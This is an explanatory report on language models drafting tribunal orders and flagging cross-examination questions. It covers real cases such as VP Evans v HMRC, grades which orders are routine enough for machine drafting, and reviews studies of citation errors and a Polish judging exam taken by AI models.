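# AI Drafting of Tribunal Orders and Cross-Examination Questions, and the Human Review It Needs

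## Tribunals, orders, cross-examination and language models

Judges in several countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare for hearings and write up their decisions. Most of the tools are language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given the text so far. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 US federal judges, more than 60 percent had used a popular AI tool at least once in their judicial work, and about 22 percent used AI daily or weekly (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*).

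Some judges and reformers want tribunals to use language models to draft routine orders and to identify where someone should question a witness. A human judge would review the result and sign it.

### What tribunals do

A tribunal is a body outside the ordinary courts that decides particular kinds of dispute, such as tax, immigration, employment or company matters. It has only the powers that a statute gives it, whereas the main civil courts can hear almost any kind of claim. Typically a person is challenging a government agency's action, such as a tax bill, a refused visa or a stopped benefit. Some tribunals also settle private disputes, such as those between employees and employers. Tribunal members need not all be lawyers, so a doctor may sit on a disability appeal. Hearings are usually less formal than in court, and the rules of evidence are usually looser.

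The constitutional position of tribunals varies. In England and Wales, tribunal judges belong to the judiciary. Australia's largest tribunal, the Administrative Review Tribunal, is part of the executive branch. Its president, Justice Emilios Kyrou, is a judge, but many of its members are not. In June 2026 he explained to a Canadian judicial seminar that Australia has no uniform approach to AI because each court and tribunal makes its own rules (Kyrou, 2026).

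Many people come to a tribunal without a lawyer. Legislators meant tribunals to be simple enough for that, and a lawyer may cost more than the sum in dispute. The winner often cannot recover legal costs from the loser, and public legal aid seldom covers these cases. People without lawyers increasingly turn to chatbots. In a February 2026 lecture, Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, said that people with a legal problem once turned to a lawyer, if they could find and afford one, and now start with ChatGPT or Copilot (Canadian Lawyer, *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*).

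AI helps people without lawyers to write clearer and more logical submissions, as Kyrou acknowledged, but some of them cannot tell when the text is irrelevant or made up, so the other side and the tribunal have to check it. One such person was the taxpayer in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), a case in the First-tier Tribunal, which hears first appeals against many UK government decisions. The dispute involved "inaccurate use of AI". The judge refused a request from HMRC, the UK tax authority, to strike out the appeal, which means ending it without a full hearing.

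### One case from filing to appeal

A case begins when someone files a claim or a notice of appeal. The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) began with eleven appeals against HMRC's conclusions about capital gains tax. The taxpayers had used trusts that were resident for part of the year in New Zealand or Mauritius. About £15 million was at stake.

The tribunal then gives directions, which are instructions on how the parties must prepare. Directions may set the date for exchanging witness statements, specify which documents each side must hand over, or schedule one issue to be decided before the rest. In May 2024 the tribunal directed that it would decide three preliminary issues, including whether the taxpayers had made valid claims for tax relief in time. That September the taxpayers applied for five categories of documents from HMRC. HMRC opposed the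 application, and the two sides exchanged written arguments until July 2025. Judge Christopher McNall then decided the application on the papers, without a hearing.

McNall's decision contains two parts that a machine might draft, the order and the reasons. The *order*, or operative part, tells the parties what they must or may do. HMRC had to search again for tax returns and trust forms, disclose its correspondence with the taxpayers and their agents within narrower limits than the taxpayers had asked for, and serve an updated list of documents by 4pm on 30 October 2025. It did not have to hand over internal papers or its exchanges with foreign tax authorities. The *reasons* explain why the judge made the order. For example, McNall found the first search inadequate partly because the taxpayers held eight documents for 2002 that were missing from HMRC's list. The internal papers seemed to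 McNall to have little bearing on whether the gains were taxable.

An order can be a few lines in a standard form. Reasons have to deal with the arguments that these particular parties made, and they are what the losing side studies when it considers an appeal. (How routine an order must be before a machine can safely draft it is a question in itself.)

If a case does not settle, it goes to a full hearing. The parties present documents and witnesses, and the tribunal finds the facts, applies the law and issues a final order with reasons. A dissatisfied party can then seek permission to appeal. In the tax chamber, the party must do so within 56 days of the date the tribunal sends out its decision, and the appeal goes to the Upper Tribunal, normally only on points of law.

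Machine drafting could be used whenever the tribunal issues an order, at the directions stage or after the hearing. Flagging questions for cross-examination belongs in the weeks before the hearing, once the parties have exchanged witness statements and there is a full set of papers to compare.

In the Evans case, McNall used AI mainly to summarise the parties' documents, with a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to judges. The judge treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them, and did no legal research with the tool. McNall wrote that the weighing of the arguments and the framing of the order had been "entirely mine". McNall thought the application suited this approach because everything was in writing and nobody's honesty was in question. In a case with contested witnesses, some of the evidence is oral and honesty is in question.

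### Cross-examination and who asks the questions

A witness first gives an account, in a written statement or in answer to questions from the side that called them. The opposing side then questions the witness in cross-examination, to test whether the account is accurate, complete and honest, and sometimes to draw out facts that help its own case. The cross-examiner may suggest the answer ("You read that email in March, didn't you?"), which the side that called the witness generally may not do.

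A line of cross-examination is a connected series of questions meant to test one point. Suppose a company director states that she first heard of a debt in June, but the file contains a March email to her about it. A careful questioner might have her confirm that the address is hers and that she read her messages daily before producing the email. If she sees the email first, she can say that she never opened it. Software that flags lines of cross-examination would find the June statement and the March email and set them side by side. Someone would still have to decide whether the conflict matters and in what order to put the questions.

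Who asks the questions depends on the type of hearing. In an adversarial hearing, the parties choose the evidence and question the witnesses, while the judge mostly listens and steps in to clarify. Courts in England, Australia and the United States largely work this way. In an inquisitorial hearing, the tribunal directs the inquiry and asks many of the questions itself, as judges do in much of continental Europe. Tribunals fall at various points between the two. A tax appeal with barristers on both sides looks much like a trial. In a benefits or migration case, the applicant may have no lawyer and the agency may send nobody, so the tribunal member asks most of the questions. A machine-made list of weak points in the evidence would be a lawyer's aid in the tax appeal, but in the benefits or migration case it would go straight to the person who decides the case.

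### How a language model drafts from a case file

A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more probable next time. Further training makes the model respond usefully to instructions.

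To get a draft order, the user gives the model a prompt, which might hold an instruction, the application, the other side's response and the tribunal's usual template. For every token in its vocabulary the model then calculates a probability:

P(next token | prompt and draft so far)

The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the draft and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. Names and dates from the case file tend to appear in the right places, because including them in the prompt makes them probable where an order needs a name or a date. Orders suit this method because they are highly patterned.

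On its own, a language model can use only the patterns it learned in training and what the user puts in the prompt. Document retrieval adds relevant passages from a collection of documents. The program splits the documents into passages and computes a list of numbers that represents the meaning of each one. It does the same for the user's request, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request, and puts them in the prompt before the model starts to write. Allison Goddard, a US magistrate judge in California, gave an example in Everlaw's *Bringing Generative AI to the Judiciary with Judge Allison Goddard*. She had a folder of past orders in which much of the basic law was the same but the facts differed. After loading the orders into two AI tools, she could ask for a draft of the legal standard on a given type of issue and get it from her own earlier work.

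Neither method guarantees that the draft is true. An invented authority is a case, statute or quotation cited as law that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims. A model produces it by the same process that makes its prose fluent. A citation to a UK tax tribunal decision, for example, consists of a year, the letters UKFTT, a running number and the letters TC. A model trained on thousands of these can produce another in the same format, but the format does not show whether the decision exists or concerns the point at issue. As the Victorian Law Reform Commission warned in its 2024 consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals*, such models cannot verify whether an output is true. Newer systems can look up their own citations before they answer, but only if someone has built in that step and switched it on.

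Retrieval helps because it gives the model real cases to use and link to. But the search may still return an overruled case, or the model may misdescribe a genuine one. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that two leading legal products with retrieval still made mistakes, though the products' makers told Wu that the tools have improved significantly since.

In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings that contained false quotations and cited nonexistent cases, Wu reported. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, which the judges attributed to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Neals has since banned generative AI (the kind that produces new text) from legal research and drafting in chambers. Goddard, by contrast, told the ABA Journal in *How do judges use generative AI* that she and her clerks now use AI to look for invented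 cases before an order goes out.

### The proposal

The strongest argument for machine drafting starts with a judge who has already decided the matter, or a matter that leaves little to decide. The software turns the decision into a draft, linking each fact to a page in the file and each legal proposition to its source. Before a hearing, it compares the witness statements with the documents and lists the conflicts, again with links. The judge checks all of this against the file, corrects it, removes anything unsupported, and signs. Nothing takes effect before the judge signs, and signing makes the judge answerable for every line. Judges have long worked from templates and from drafts by their clerks, so the practice is less novel than it sounds. The hours saved can go to the disputes that need them. In *Judges On AI*, the Texas federal judge Albright sees the same benefit in handing administrative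 and organizational work to AI.

Xavier Rodriguez, another federal judge in Texas, already works in much this way. He told Wu that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided the case. Before a hearing, he may ask it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument and questions for the attorneys. Questioning a witness is a different exercise. Rodriguez comes closer to it with motions for summary judgment, which ask a court to decide a case without a trial. Using a hypothetical age discrimination case, he described uploading the whole record, which can include volumes of witness testimony, and asking the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. Goddard also asks AI to suggest questions for the parties based on their briefs. "Some of it is junk," she told the ABA Journal, but she finds that weighing the suggestions helps her think.

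Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told colleagues in *AI in Chambers* (2025) that a tool may help judges write, but "it cannot decide for us". Schlegel's *The Order of Work* describes a workflow for a commercial dispute. The system checks that the filing meets the court's rules and that the cited cases are accurate, and a clerk reviews the briefs before the tools can produce timelines, summaries and a neutral memo that sets out the issues and arguments without a conclusion. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) lists drafting routine administrative orders and summarising witness depositions among acceptable uses.

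Interest extends beyond the United States. The UK government plans to try out AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research for Crown Court judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants*. In Australia, Lorraine Walker retired as chief magistrate of the Australian Capital Territory in March 2026. In an interview that November with Neilson (2026), *Using AI to bring courtrooms out of the 'dark ages'*, she argued for introducing regulated AI and counted the court's failure to computerise its filing and record-keeping among "my biggest failures".

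Others expect machines to do more than draft. Vos (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that economics will make it inevitable that machines inform or direct routine judicial decisions, at first only where the parties agree. Vos would keep human judges for final appeals about basic rights, and would want legislation and informed consent before citizens gave up a human decision. Arbitration, in which parties choose a private decision-maker, has already moved in this direction. In December 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced that it was offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, as Vos noted in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AI in Arbitration*. The AI evaluates the claims and prepares a draft award, which a human arbitrator reviews. The machine therefore assesses the merits before the human does, which is the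 reverse of the order Rodriguez follows.

Australian tribunals have taken the opposite approach. Under the Administrative Review Tribunal's code of conduct, members who are not judges must not use generative AI to produce any part of their reasons, or even to get feedback on reasons they have already written. Kyrou justifies the ban chiefly by the oath of office, arguing that a decision-maker who shares the task of deciding with an AI application acts inconsistently with that oath. The code lets members use AI for general research if they verify the results, but they may not enter any tribunal information or party data into a generative AI application. That rule alone would prevent them from using AI to draft anything from a case file. A member bound by the code who had AI summarise the parties' papers, as McNall did in the Evans case, would breach it.

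## Which orders are basic enough for a machine to draft

A basic order settles a procedural or agreed matter and requires little evaluation of evidence or law. An order's length is a poor guide to whether it is basic, since "The appeal is struck out" ends a case in five words, while a timetable for a large tax appeal can fill three pages with nothing that either side would dispute.

Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia made a similar distinction in September 2026, when he ordered the parties to a class action involving McDonald's to look into using AI to make sense of a huge body of information. He wanted technology to do "work which does not itself require human judgment", as Milo reported in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). Sorting documents fits that description more easily than making orders does, because somebody has to decide that even the most routine order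 is right for the case, though some orders require less judgment than others.

Tribunals already decide which orders are simple enough to delegate. In May 2024 Sir Keith Lindblom, then Senior President of Tribunals in the UK, issued a statement authorising legally qualified staff to carry out judicial functions in the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Keith Lindblom* page. Orders that a tribunal would leave to such staff are natural candidates for machine drafting. But a staff member who opens the file to extend a deadline may find a letter saying that the appellant is in hospital, which software set up only to fill in the new date would miss.

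### Templates, generated text and reasons

In template filling, judges write and approve the wording in advance, and the software inserts names, dates and sums from the file. A reviewer has to check for wrong entries or the wrong template. When a language model generates the text, any word can be wrong, including a "may" that should have been "must". Consent orders and timetables seldom need generated text.

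Drafting an order is also a smaller task than drafting the reasons for it. For procedural and final decisions throughout the First-tier Tribunal, the *Practice Direction from the Senior President of Tribunals* (Lindblom, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, June 2024) requires reasons to explain to the parties why they won or lost, and to let an appeal court see whether the tribunal made an error of law. Reasons need to cover only the main issues in dispute, and a few paragraphs may be enough. Some decisions need no written reasons, or need them only if a party asks.

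How much explanation an order needs is therefore a better measure of whether it is basic than its length. If one sentence would explain it ("Both parties agree, and the hearing date stands"), the order is probably basic, and a machine has little to write. If the losing side could fairly expect a page of explanation, the judge has something to evaluate.

A language model can argue fluently for either granting or refusing an application. If it writes the reasons after the judge has decided, they may be good reasons that the judge never had. Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2024) describes a court in Shenzhen, in southern China, where the judge reaches an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the result. Liu and Li suggest that this may reinforce the judge's initial beliefs, including any errors, although their experiment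 with real judges gave mixed evidence.

### Grading the common orders

The grades below assume a tribunal that works roughly as the UK ones do.

| Order | What the judge must decide | What could slip through in a draft | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent order | Whether the tribunal has power to make it, and whether the terms are clear and proper | A term that one side never accepted | Basic, if both sides have approved the exact terms |
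| Standard timetable | Whether the usual steps and dates suit the case | A limit on evidence or a penalty for lateness, carried over from the template | Basic, if it contains only steps and dates |
| Unopposed adjournment | Whether the delay is justified | An assumption that silence means agreement | Usually basic |
| Extension of time | Why the party needs it, and what it costs the other side | An assumption that the excuse is good enough | Basic if short and agreed; not basic for a late appeal |
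| Disclosure ruling | Which documents matter, and whether the search is worth its cost | The scope of the search | Not basic if contested |
| Strike-out | Whether the fault justifies ending the case | A finding that the party was to blame | Not basic |
| Costs | Whether anyone should pay, and how much | A finding of unreasonable conduct, or a figure | Not basic unless agreed |
| Final decision that turns on credibility | Whom to believe, and why | The choice of whom to believe | Not basic |

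Almost any order gets a lower grade when the parties agree to it, because they have done the evaluating themselves. The judge must still review the order, because one party may have had a lawyer while the other signed without understanding what they were giving up. In the UK tax tribunal, a judge makes a consent order only if they consider it appropriate.

A party's silence is weaker support for an order than its agreement. Suppose an agency asks to postpone a benefits hearing by three months and the claimant does not reply. The draft might read "there being no objection, the hearing is adjourned". That is accurate, but the claimant may be living without the disputed payment and may not have understood that she could object. A judge can see this from the file but not from the draft alone, which shows only that the application was unopposed.

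Two orders extending time can have the same wording but require very different amounts of judgment. "Time is extended to 14 March" might give a party another week to serve a witness statement, or it might let in an appeal filed a year late. For the late appeal, the judge has to weigh the length of the delay, the explanation for it and the fairness of reopening the matter. Refusing that extension ends the case, just as striking it out would.

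The type of order is thus only a starting point, and somebody must decide which grade applies to each case. Schlegel, whose framework recommends starting with routine motions that have limited filings, leaves this to the judge or a clerk. That person reads the briefs and the record without any generative AI, works out the direction of the case, and only then considers whether AI help is appropriate. If software did the sorting and wrongly classed a case as routine, the reviewer would get a routine-looking draft and have little reason to look further.

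### Two hard examples

Suppose a woman without a lawyer is appealing against a tax penalty. The tribunal directed her to send a list of documents by 1 May and has received nothing by June. Software can find all of this in the file and fill in a strike-out order without factual errors.

Under the tax tribunal's rules, if the earlier direction said that failure to comply *would* lead to a strike-out, the appeal ends automatically when the deadline passes. If it said that failure *could* lead to one, a judge must decide whether to make the order. The judge then needs to know whether the direction reached the appellant, whether she understood it, why she missed the date, and whether a final warning would be enough. Much of that may not be in the file, because she has not written to the tribunal. The order therefore does not meet the definition of basic, although it is short, procedural and unopposed.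 The wording also matters when the original directions are drafted, because using "would" instead of "could" in the timetable means that the appeal will end automatically if the appellant is late.

Judges sometimes refuse these applications, as the First-tier Tribunal did in Gary Elden's case. HMRC relied on a different ground in that case, his failure to co-operate with the tribunal. The rule requires a failure so serious that the tribunal cannot deal with the case fairly and justly. A draft based on HMRC's side of such an application could get every date right and still propose the wrong result.

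The other example looks even more harmless. An employment tribunal issues "standard" directions that set dates for documents and witness statements and limit each party to two witnesses. The employee says that her manager bullied her on three occasions, each in front of a different colleague. The employer denies all of it, and its only witness is the manager. The limit applies to both parties but excludes evidence only from the employee.

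Tribunals can limit the number of witnesses, and often have good reason to. To set a fair limit, a judge needs some idea of what each witness would say, but standard directions usually go out before the parties have exchanged statements. So the definition of "basic" has to be applied to each line of an order separately. In these directions, the dates are basic but the witness limit is not. A template could omit the limit, or leave the number blank so that a judge has to choose it.

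### VP Evans v HMRC

Contested disclosure is in the lower half of the table, yet Judge Christopher McNall chose a disclosure application for his first reported use of AI, in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The case shows how much judgment a procedural ruling can involve and which part of the work the judge gave to the software.

HMRC said it had already gone through nine boxes and disclosed 417 documents, and that another search would serve no purpose. The taxpayers relied on the eight documents missing from HMRC's list, and on letters from 2009 and 2011 that appeared to contradict HMRC's position on whether it had ever accepted their claims. McNall gave five possible reasons why the letters were missing from HMRC's case, ranging from an inadequate search to a view that they were irrelevant. He concluded that the taxpayers' complaint had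 some substance. HMRC also cited a ruling in what it described as parallel proceedings, but McNall gave the ruling no weight, partly because he had seen only extracts.

McNall then made an order that neither side had proposed. It covered correspondence from April 2000 to January 2009, and HMRC could leave out letters about the valuation of assets or other users of the tax scheme. HMRC had to produce documents that harmed its own case, which he acknowledged departed from the usual rule. If documents no longer existed, it had to say when it last had them and what happened to them. He chose the October deadline himself, reasoning that a second search should be quicker than the first. A generated draft could have included a plausible version of any of these terms, but including it would have meant making a decision.

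The order in Evans was not basic by the definition used here. McNall called the application "well-suited" to AI because it was all on paper and nobody's honesty was in question. Those are good reasons for letting software summarise a case, since everything that matters is in text it can process, but they do not make the ruling easy.

The judge said he used the private Copilot tool "principally" for summarising, which leaves room for some minor use that he did not describe. But he framed the order himself, so the decision is not evidence that AI drafted it.

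The headline of Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* (2025) suggested otherwise, although the article quoted McNall's account correctly. The article ended with a note that ChatGPT had helped to write it. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* (2025) described his use of AI accurately. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025), called the use ancillary and said it could not be compared to a decision on substantive issues or oral evidence.

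A summary can still affect the result. It could easily have mentioned the 417 documents that HMRC had disclosed and omitted that eight were missing. The barrister Brendan McGurk expects parties to start asking for the summaries and for an account of how the judge checked them. *Use of AI in the Tribunal* (McGurk, 2025) nonetheless counts summarising among the least controversial uses of AI. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator already has the parties check its summaries of their submissions before it prepares a draft award, according to Milo.

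McNall relied on Lindblom's practice direction as his authority for using AI. It encourages tribunals to make full use of "any tools and techniques" that help them produce decisions swiftly. The direction does not mention AI, but McNall regarded AI as such a tool, and McGurk thinks the wording clearly covers it. McNall also cited the Upper Tribunal's requirement in *Medpro* that a decision show the judge's independent judgment. The practice direction does not distinguish orders that suit machine drafting from those that do not.

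### Systems already in use

The large drafting systems in Germany, Brazil and China run in courts rather than tribunals, and much of what they draft goes well beyond basic orders.

Germany's OLGA comes closest to template filling. The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart introduced it with IBM in 2022 to deal with appeals by car owners over diesel engines rigged to pass emissions tests. The files were repetitive and long, with some appeal documents running to more than 180 pages. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how the system works. Judges define the groups of cases and the facts that matter, such as the engine type, purchase price and mileage. OLGA finds those facts in the lower court's judgment and the parties' briefs, and sorts the cases into the groups. Where the judges consider an appeal plainly unfounded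 and see no need for a hearing, OLGA inserts the facts into a decision template. The judge can click through to the place in the file where each fact came from. If the software finds contradictory facts, the judge decides how to classify the case.

These decisions end appeals, so they are not basic orders in themselves. What makes them suitable is that the judges have decided the recurring legal question once and put their answer in the template. That works only while the answer is good law. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that owners could claim 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not intended to deceive them. The Stuttgart team then had to redesign the system around a new calculation. On Spoenle's account, no damage remains if

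current value of the car + value of the use already made of it > purchase price

If a car cost €30,000, is now worth €14,000 and has provided €17,000 worth of use, the total is €31,000, more than the price, so the claim fails. Software can do that sum reliably if the inputs are right. In 2024 the court tested the new procedure on no more than 100 cases for each panel of judges before extending it. Owners had filed more than 28,000 appeals in all, and fewer than 5,000 remained in autumn 2025. Spoenle attributes the drop partly to the software, but there was no comparison group, and the flow of new diesel cases had also dried up. In Frankfurt, a system called FRAUKE takes a similar approach to airline passengers' claims. Metz (2024), in *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz*, describes it as an electronic "judgment configurator".

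Brazil's courts have gone further and are building their own generative AI systems to cope with what *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) calls the world's highest rate of litigation. The local news site Itabira Online reported that national rules approved in February 2025 allow generative AI to draft decisions, provided that the judge interprets, checks and revises the drafts and remains fully responsible. That same month, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the country's highest court for most questions of federal law, launched a drafting tool called STJ Logos.

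By June 2026, staff had used the tool's main features to help draft 261,117 decisions, according to the STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026). At the court's 2025 rate of 781,783 decisions a year, that is a little under a quarter of its output. The tool's contribution to each draft could have ranged from a paragraph to the whole text. Judges' offices that used it for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25 percent more decisions in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. Over the same period, the court brought in 350 temporary judges and 214 new staff, most of whom went to those offices, so how much of the increase came from the software is unknown.

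In China, the Shenzhen court's system now covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation. Judges there handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and dozens of other cities are due to adopt the system, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that the high court in Hainan has halved the time it takes to produce judgments since adopting a drafting system.

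AI drafting can go far beyond basic orders, as a case in Kunshan, near Shanghai, shows. After a hearing about whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe, Judge Zhao Yating generated more than 70 percent of the draft judgment with one click. Zhao told the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) that the style needed work but that "the reasoning and outcome" were highly satisfactory. If the draft contained the outcome, the software had proposed an answer to the disputed question of whether the company had met its duty.

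China's official position is more cautious. The Supreme People's Court has limited AI to an assisting role since 2022, and its president repeated this in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). In May 2026, the Shenzhen court and three research institutes published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Meng and Liu suggest automating the repetitive work of serving documents, entering data and answering simple queries. They warn that core judicial powers could pass improperly to the software, leaving the judge with only a nominal role.

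## How reliably AI drafts orders and reasons

Judge Zhao Yating was highly satisfied with the machine draft in the Kunshan case, but one judge's opinion of one draft does not show how often such drafts are right. A draft can fail in four ways. It can cite law that does not exist, misreport the file, apply the law wrongly, or change when the same case is presented in a different order or in different words. Avoiding one of these errors is little evidence that a model will avoid the others. In the Polish tests described below, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracted dates and fees from case descriptions almost without error, but scored zero for its use of the law when it had to write a judgment.

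Most of the tests used models from 2024 and 2025, which their makers have since replaced with stronger ones. The error rates are probably out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

### True citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The prompts called for the kinds of documents in which US courts had already found invented cases. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

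These figures are minimums, because a real case passed the test even if it was cited for something it never decided. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a reviewer has more citations to check and each is harder to check.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole draft. Suppose each citation has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all ten citations in a draft are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82 percent. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

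1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

So about 18 percent of ten-citation drafts would contain a wrong citation. At GPT-4o's rate of 1.23 percent the figure would be 12 percent, and at GPT-5.1's 6.57 percent it would be 49 percent. For 95 percent of such drafts to have no wrong citations, the error rate per citation would have to fall to about 0.5 percent. Errors probably cluster, since a model trained on little text about an area of law is likely to get several citations wrong in the same draft. Fewer drafts would then contain errors, but those drafts would contain more of them on average.

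Models seldom leave a citation blank when they cannot recall a case. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models on citing cases from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying or completing a citation. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 models had a rate of misleading answers above 94 percent, where a misleading answer is a specific authority that was wrong or barely matched the right one. This is a test of the worst case, since a sensible tribunal would connect the model to a legal database. But it suggests that a draft may still contain a citation when a database search finds nothing.

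In 2024, Stanford researchers found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research tools. The Victorian Law Reform Commission repeated these figures that year, but they are now out of date.

Software can also check citations after the draft is written. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 legal excerpts, many containing errors of five kinds: cases that do not exist, names that do not match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstatements of what a case decided. The best checker, GPT-5 working as an agent with access to legal databases, found 84.4 percent of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55 percent. Together the two figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false. It caught 83.2 percent of the misstatements but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to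 find without a paid subscription. The agent also found mistakes in briefs that lawyers had filed before they had language models.

False citations are mainly a risk in a tribunal's reasons. A timetable or consent order might cite a rule or two, but these are usually the same each time, so a template can supply them.

### Faithful summary of the file

Models have done best on narrow questions of fact. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes about public contracts, such as a company's complaint that a public body wrongly rejected its bid. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could extract the facts the Chamber needs for its formal checks, such as when the appeal arrived, what fee the appellant paid, and whether a representative had shown authority to act. Over 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 percent accuracy on yes-or-no facts and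 98.1 percent on dates, sums and numbers. The researchers' system then inserted the facts into prewritten sentences, much as OLGA fills in a template in Stuttgart.

Small error rates add up here too. If a case depends on nine such facts and the model gets each one right 98.1 percent of the time, about one case in six will contain a mistake (again assuming the errors are independent). GPT-4.1 was least accurate, at 94.9 percent, in judging whether there was a clear reason to end the case without a full judgment, such as the appellant withdrawing the complaint or the public body accepting it. A tribunal might well want a machine to draft the order in such cases. Exam cases also state the relevant details clearly, whereas in a real case, as Karp and colleagues acknowledge, the system would have to find them in a collection of legal documents.

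Extracting listed facts is easier than summarising because someone has already decided which facts matter. A summary that left out the eight missing documents in *Evans* could still pass an extraction test.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of a summary matters in a simulated court built around 100 real Chinese civil cases. One model acted as the judge and another as both the plaintiff and the defendant. Each case went through five stages, from the opening to the judgment. A model summarised the evidence and the debate for the later stages because the full transcript would have been long and repetitive.

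The researchers replaced only the summarising model with a weaker one on 30 of the cases. The overall score for how well the judgments matched the real court's fell by 7 to 9 percent. The biggest losses were on who was liable, how much they owed and who won, while the score for choosing statutes fell less. The judge model stayed the same, so the weaker summaries are the likely cause, although 30 cases is a small sample. A human judge who reads a summary instead of the file depends on it in much the same way as the judge model did.

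The staged hearing itself raised scores by only 2 to 7 percent, depending on the model, compared with writing a judgment straight from the facts. The most consistent gain was in dividing liability between the parties. A language model, Kimi K2.5, did all the marking, and it had also acted as the judge in one of the set-ups. The Polish researchers compared a language model's marks with those of human examiners and found that the model's marks can be far too generous.

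### The Polish judging exam

Karp and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, take the exam for people who want to join the National Appeal Chamber. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions, a written judgment and an interview, but the researchers left out the interview. The models took the other two parts after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits, and the researchers submitted the first output without correcting it. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search a collection of past rulings, summaries and legal commentary.

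On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent and Bielik 70. Claude scored 40, because a cap on requests left it time for only 30 of the 50 questions, of which it got 20 right. The examiners had expected more than 90 percent. The design of the search made a large difference. GPT-4.1 later scored 84 percent with a simpler search of the legislation that included the answer options in the query. Claude scored 54 percent with the same search, but 64 percent with no search.

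In the written case, a public body had rejected a company's bid over an incomplete document. According to the answer key, the company should win because the public body ought to have asked it for what was missing. Candidates also had to work out that a deadline falling on a Saturday moved to the Monday and that the company had paid too high a fee, and decide who should bear the costs. To pass, a candidate needed at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

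| Written judgment | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logic | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **Examiners' total** | 100 | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| **Total when GPT-4o did the marking** | 100 | 88 | 90 | 85 |

All three models failed, and none scored any points for choosing and applying the right law. GPT-4.1 constructed the order correctly but relied on rulings that had little to do with the case and, in the examiners' words, "invented a problem not present in the case". It also named a panel of several members when the case required one. Claude's order was largely right, but its reasons were contradictory and cited articles that do not exist. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal.

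Claude's paper shows why a reviewer has to check the order and the reasons separately. A reviewer who checked only whether the right side had won might have approved it, and the losing side would then have received reasons that were easy to attack on appeal.

The examiners also found GPT-4.1's text nearly indistinguishable from a real judgment, and at first glance the flawed drafts seemed legally valid even to them. "It looks legitimate until you read it carefully," they noted of GPT-4.1's paper. A human candidate who writes in a confident legal style usually knows some law, but a language model can produce the style without the knowledge, so style is a poor guide to how closely a draft needs checking.

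The scores have several limitations. The models wrote judgments in only one case and had no special training in Polish procurement law. The examiners knew that software had written the papers, which may have made them harsher, although they said the work was too far below human standards for this to matter. The researchers also suspect that they chose the wrong material for the models to search. They supplied past rulings, but the exam depended mainly on statutes, and the models cited rulings that did not fit.

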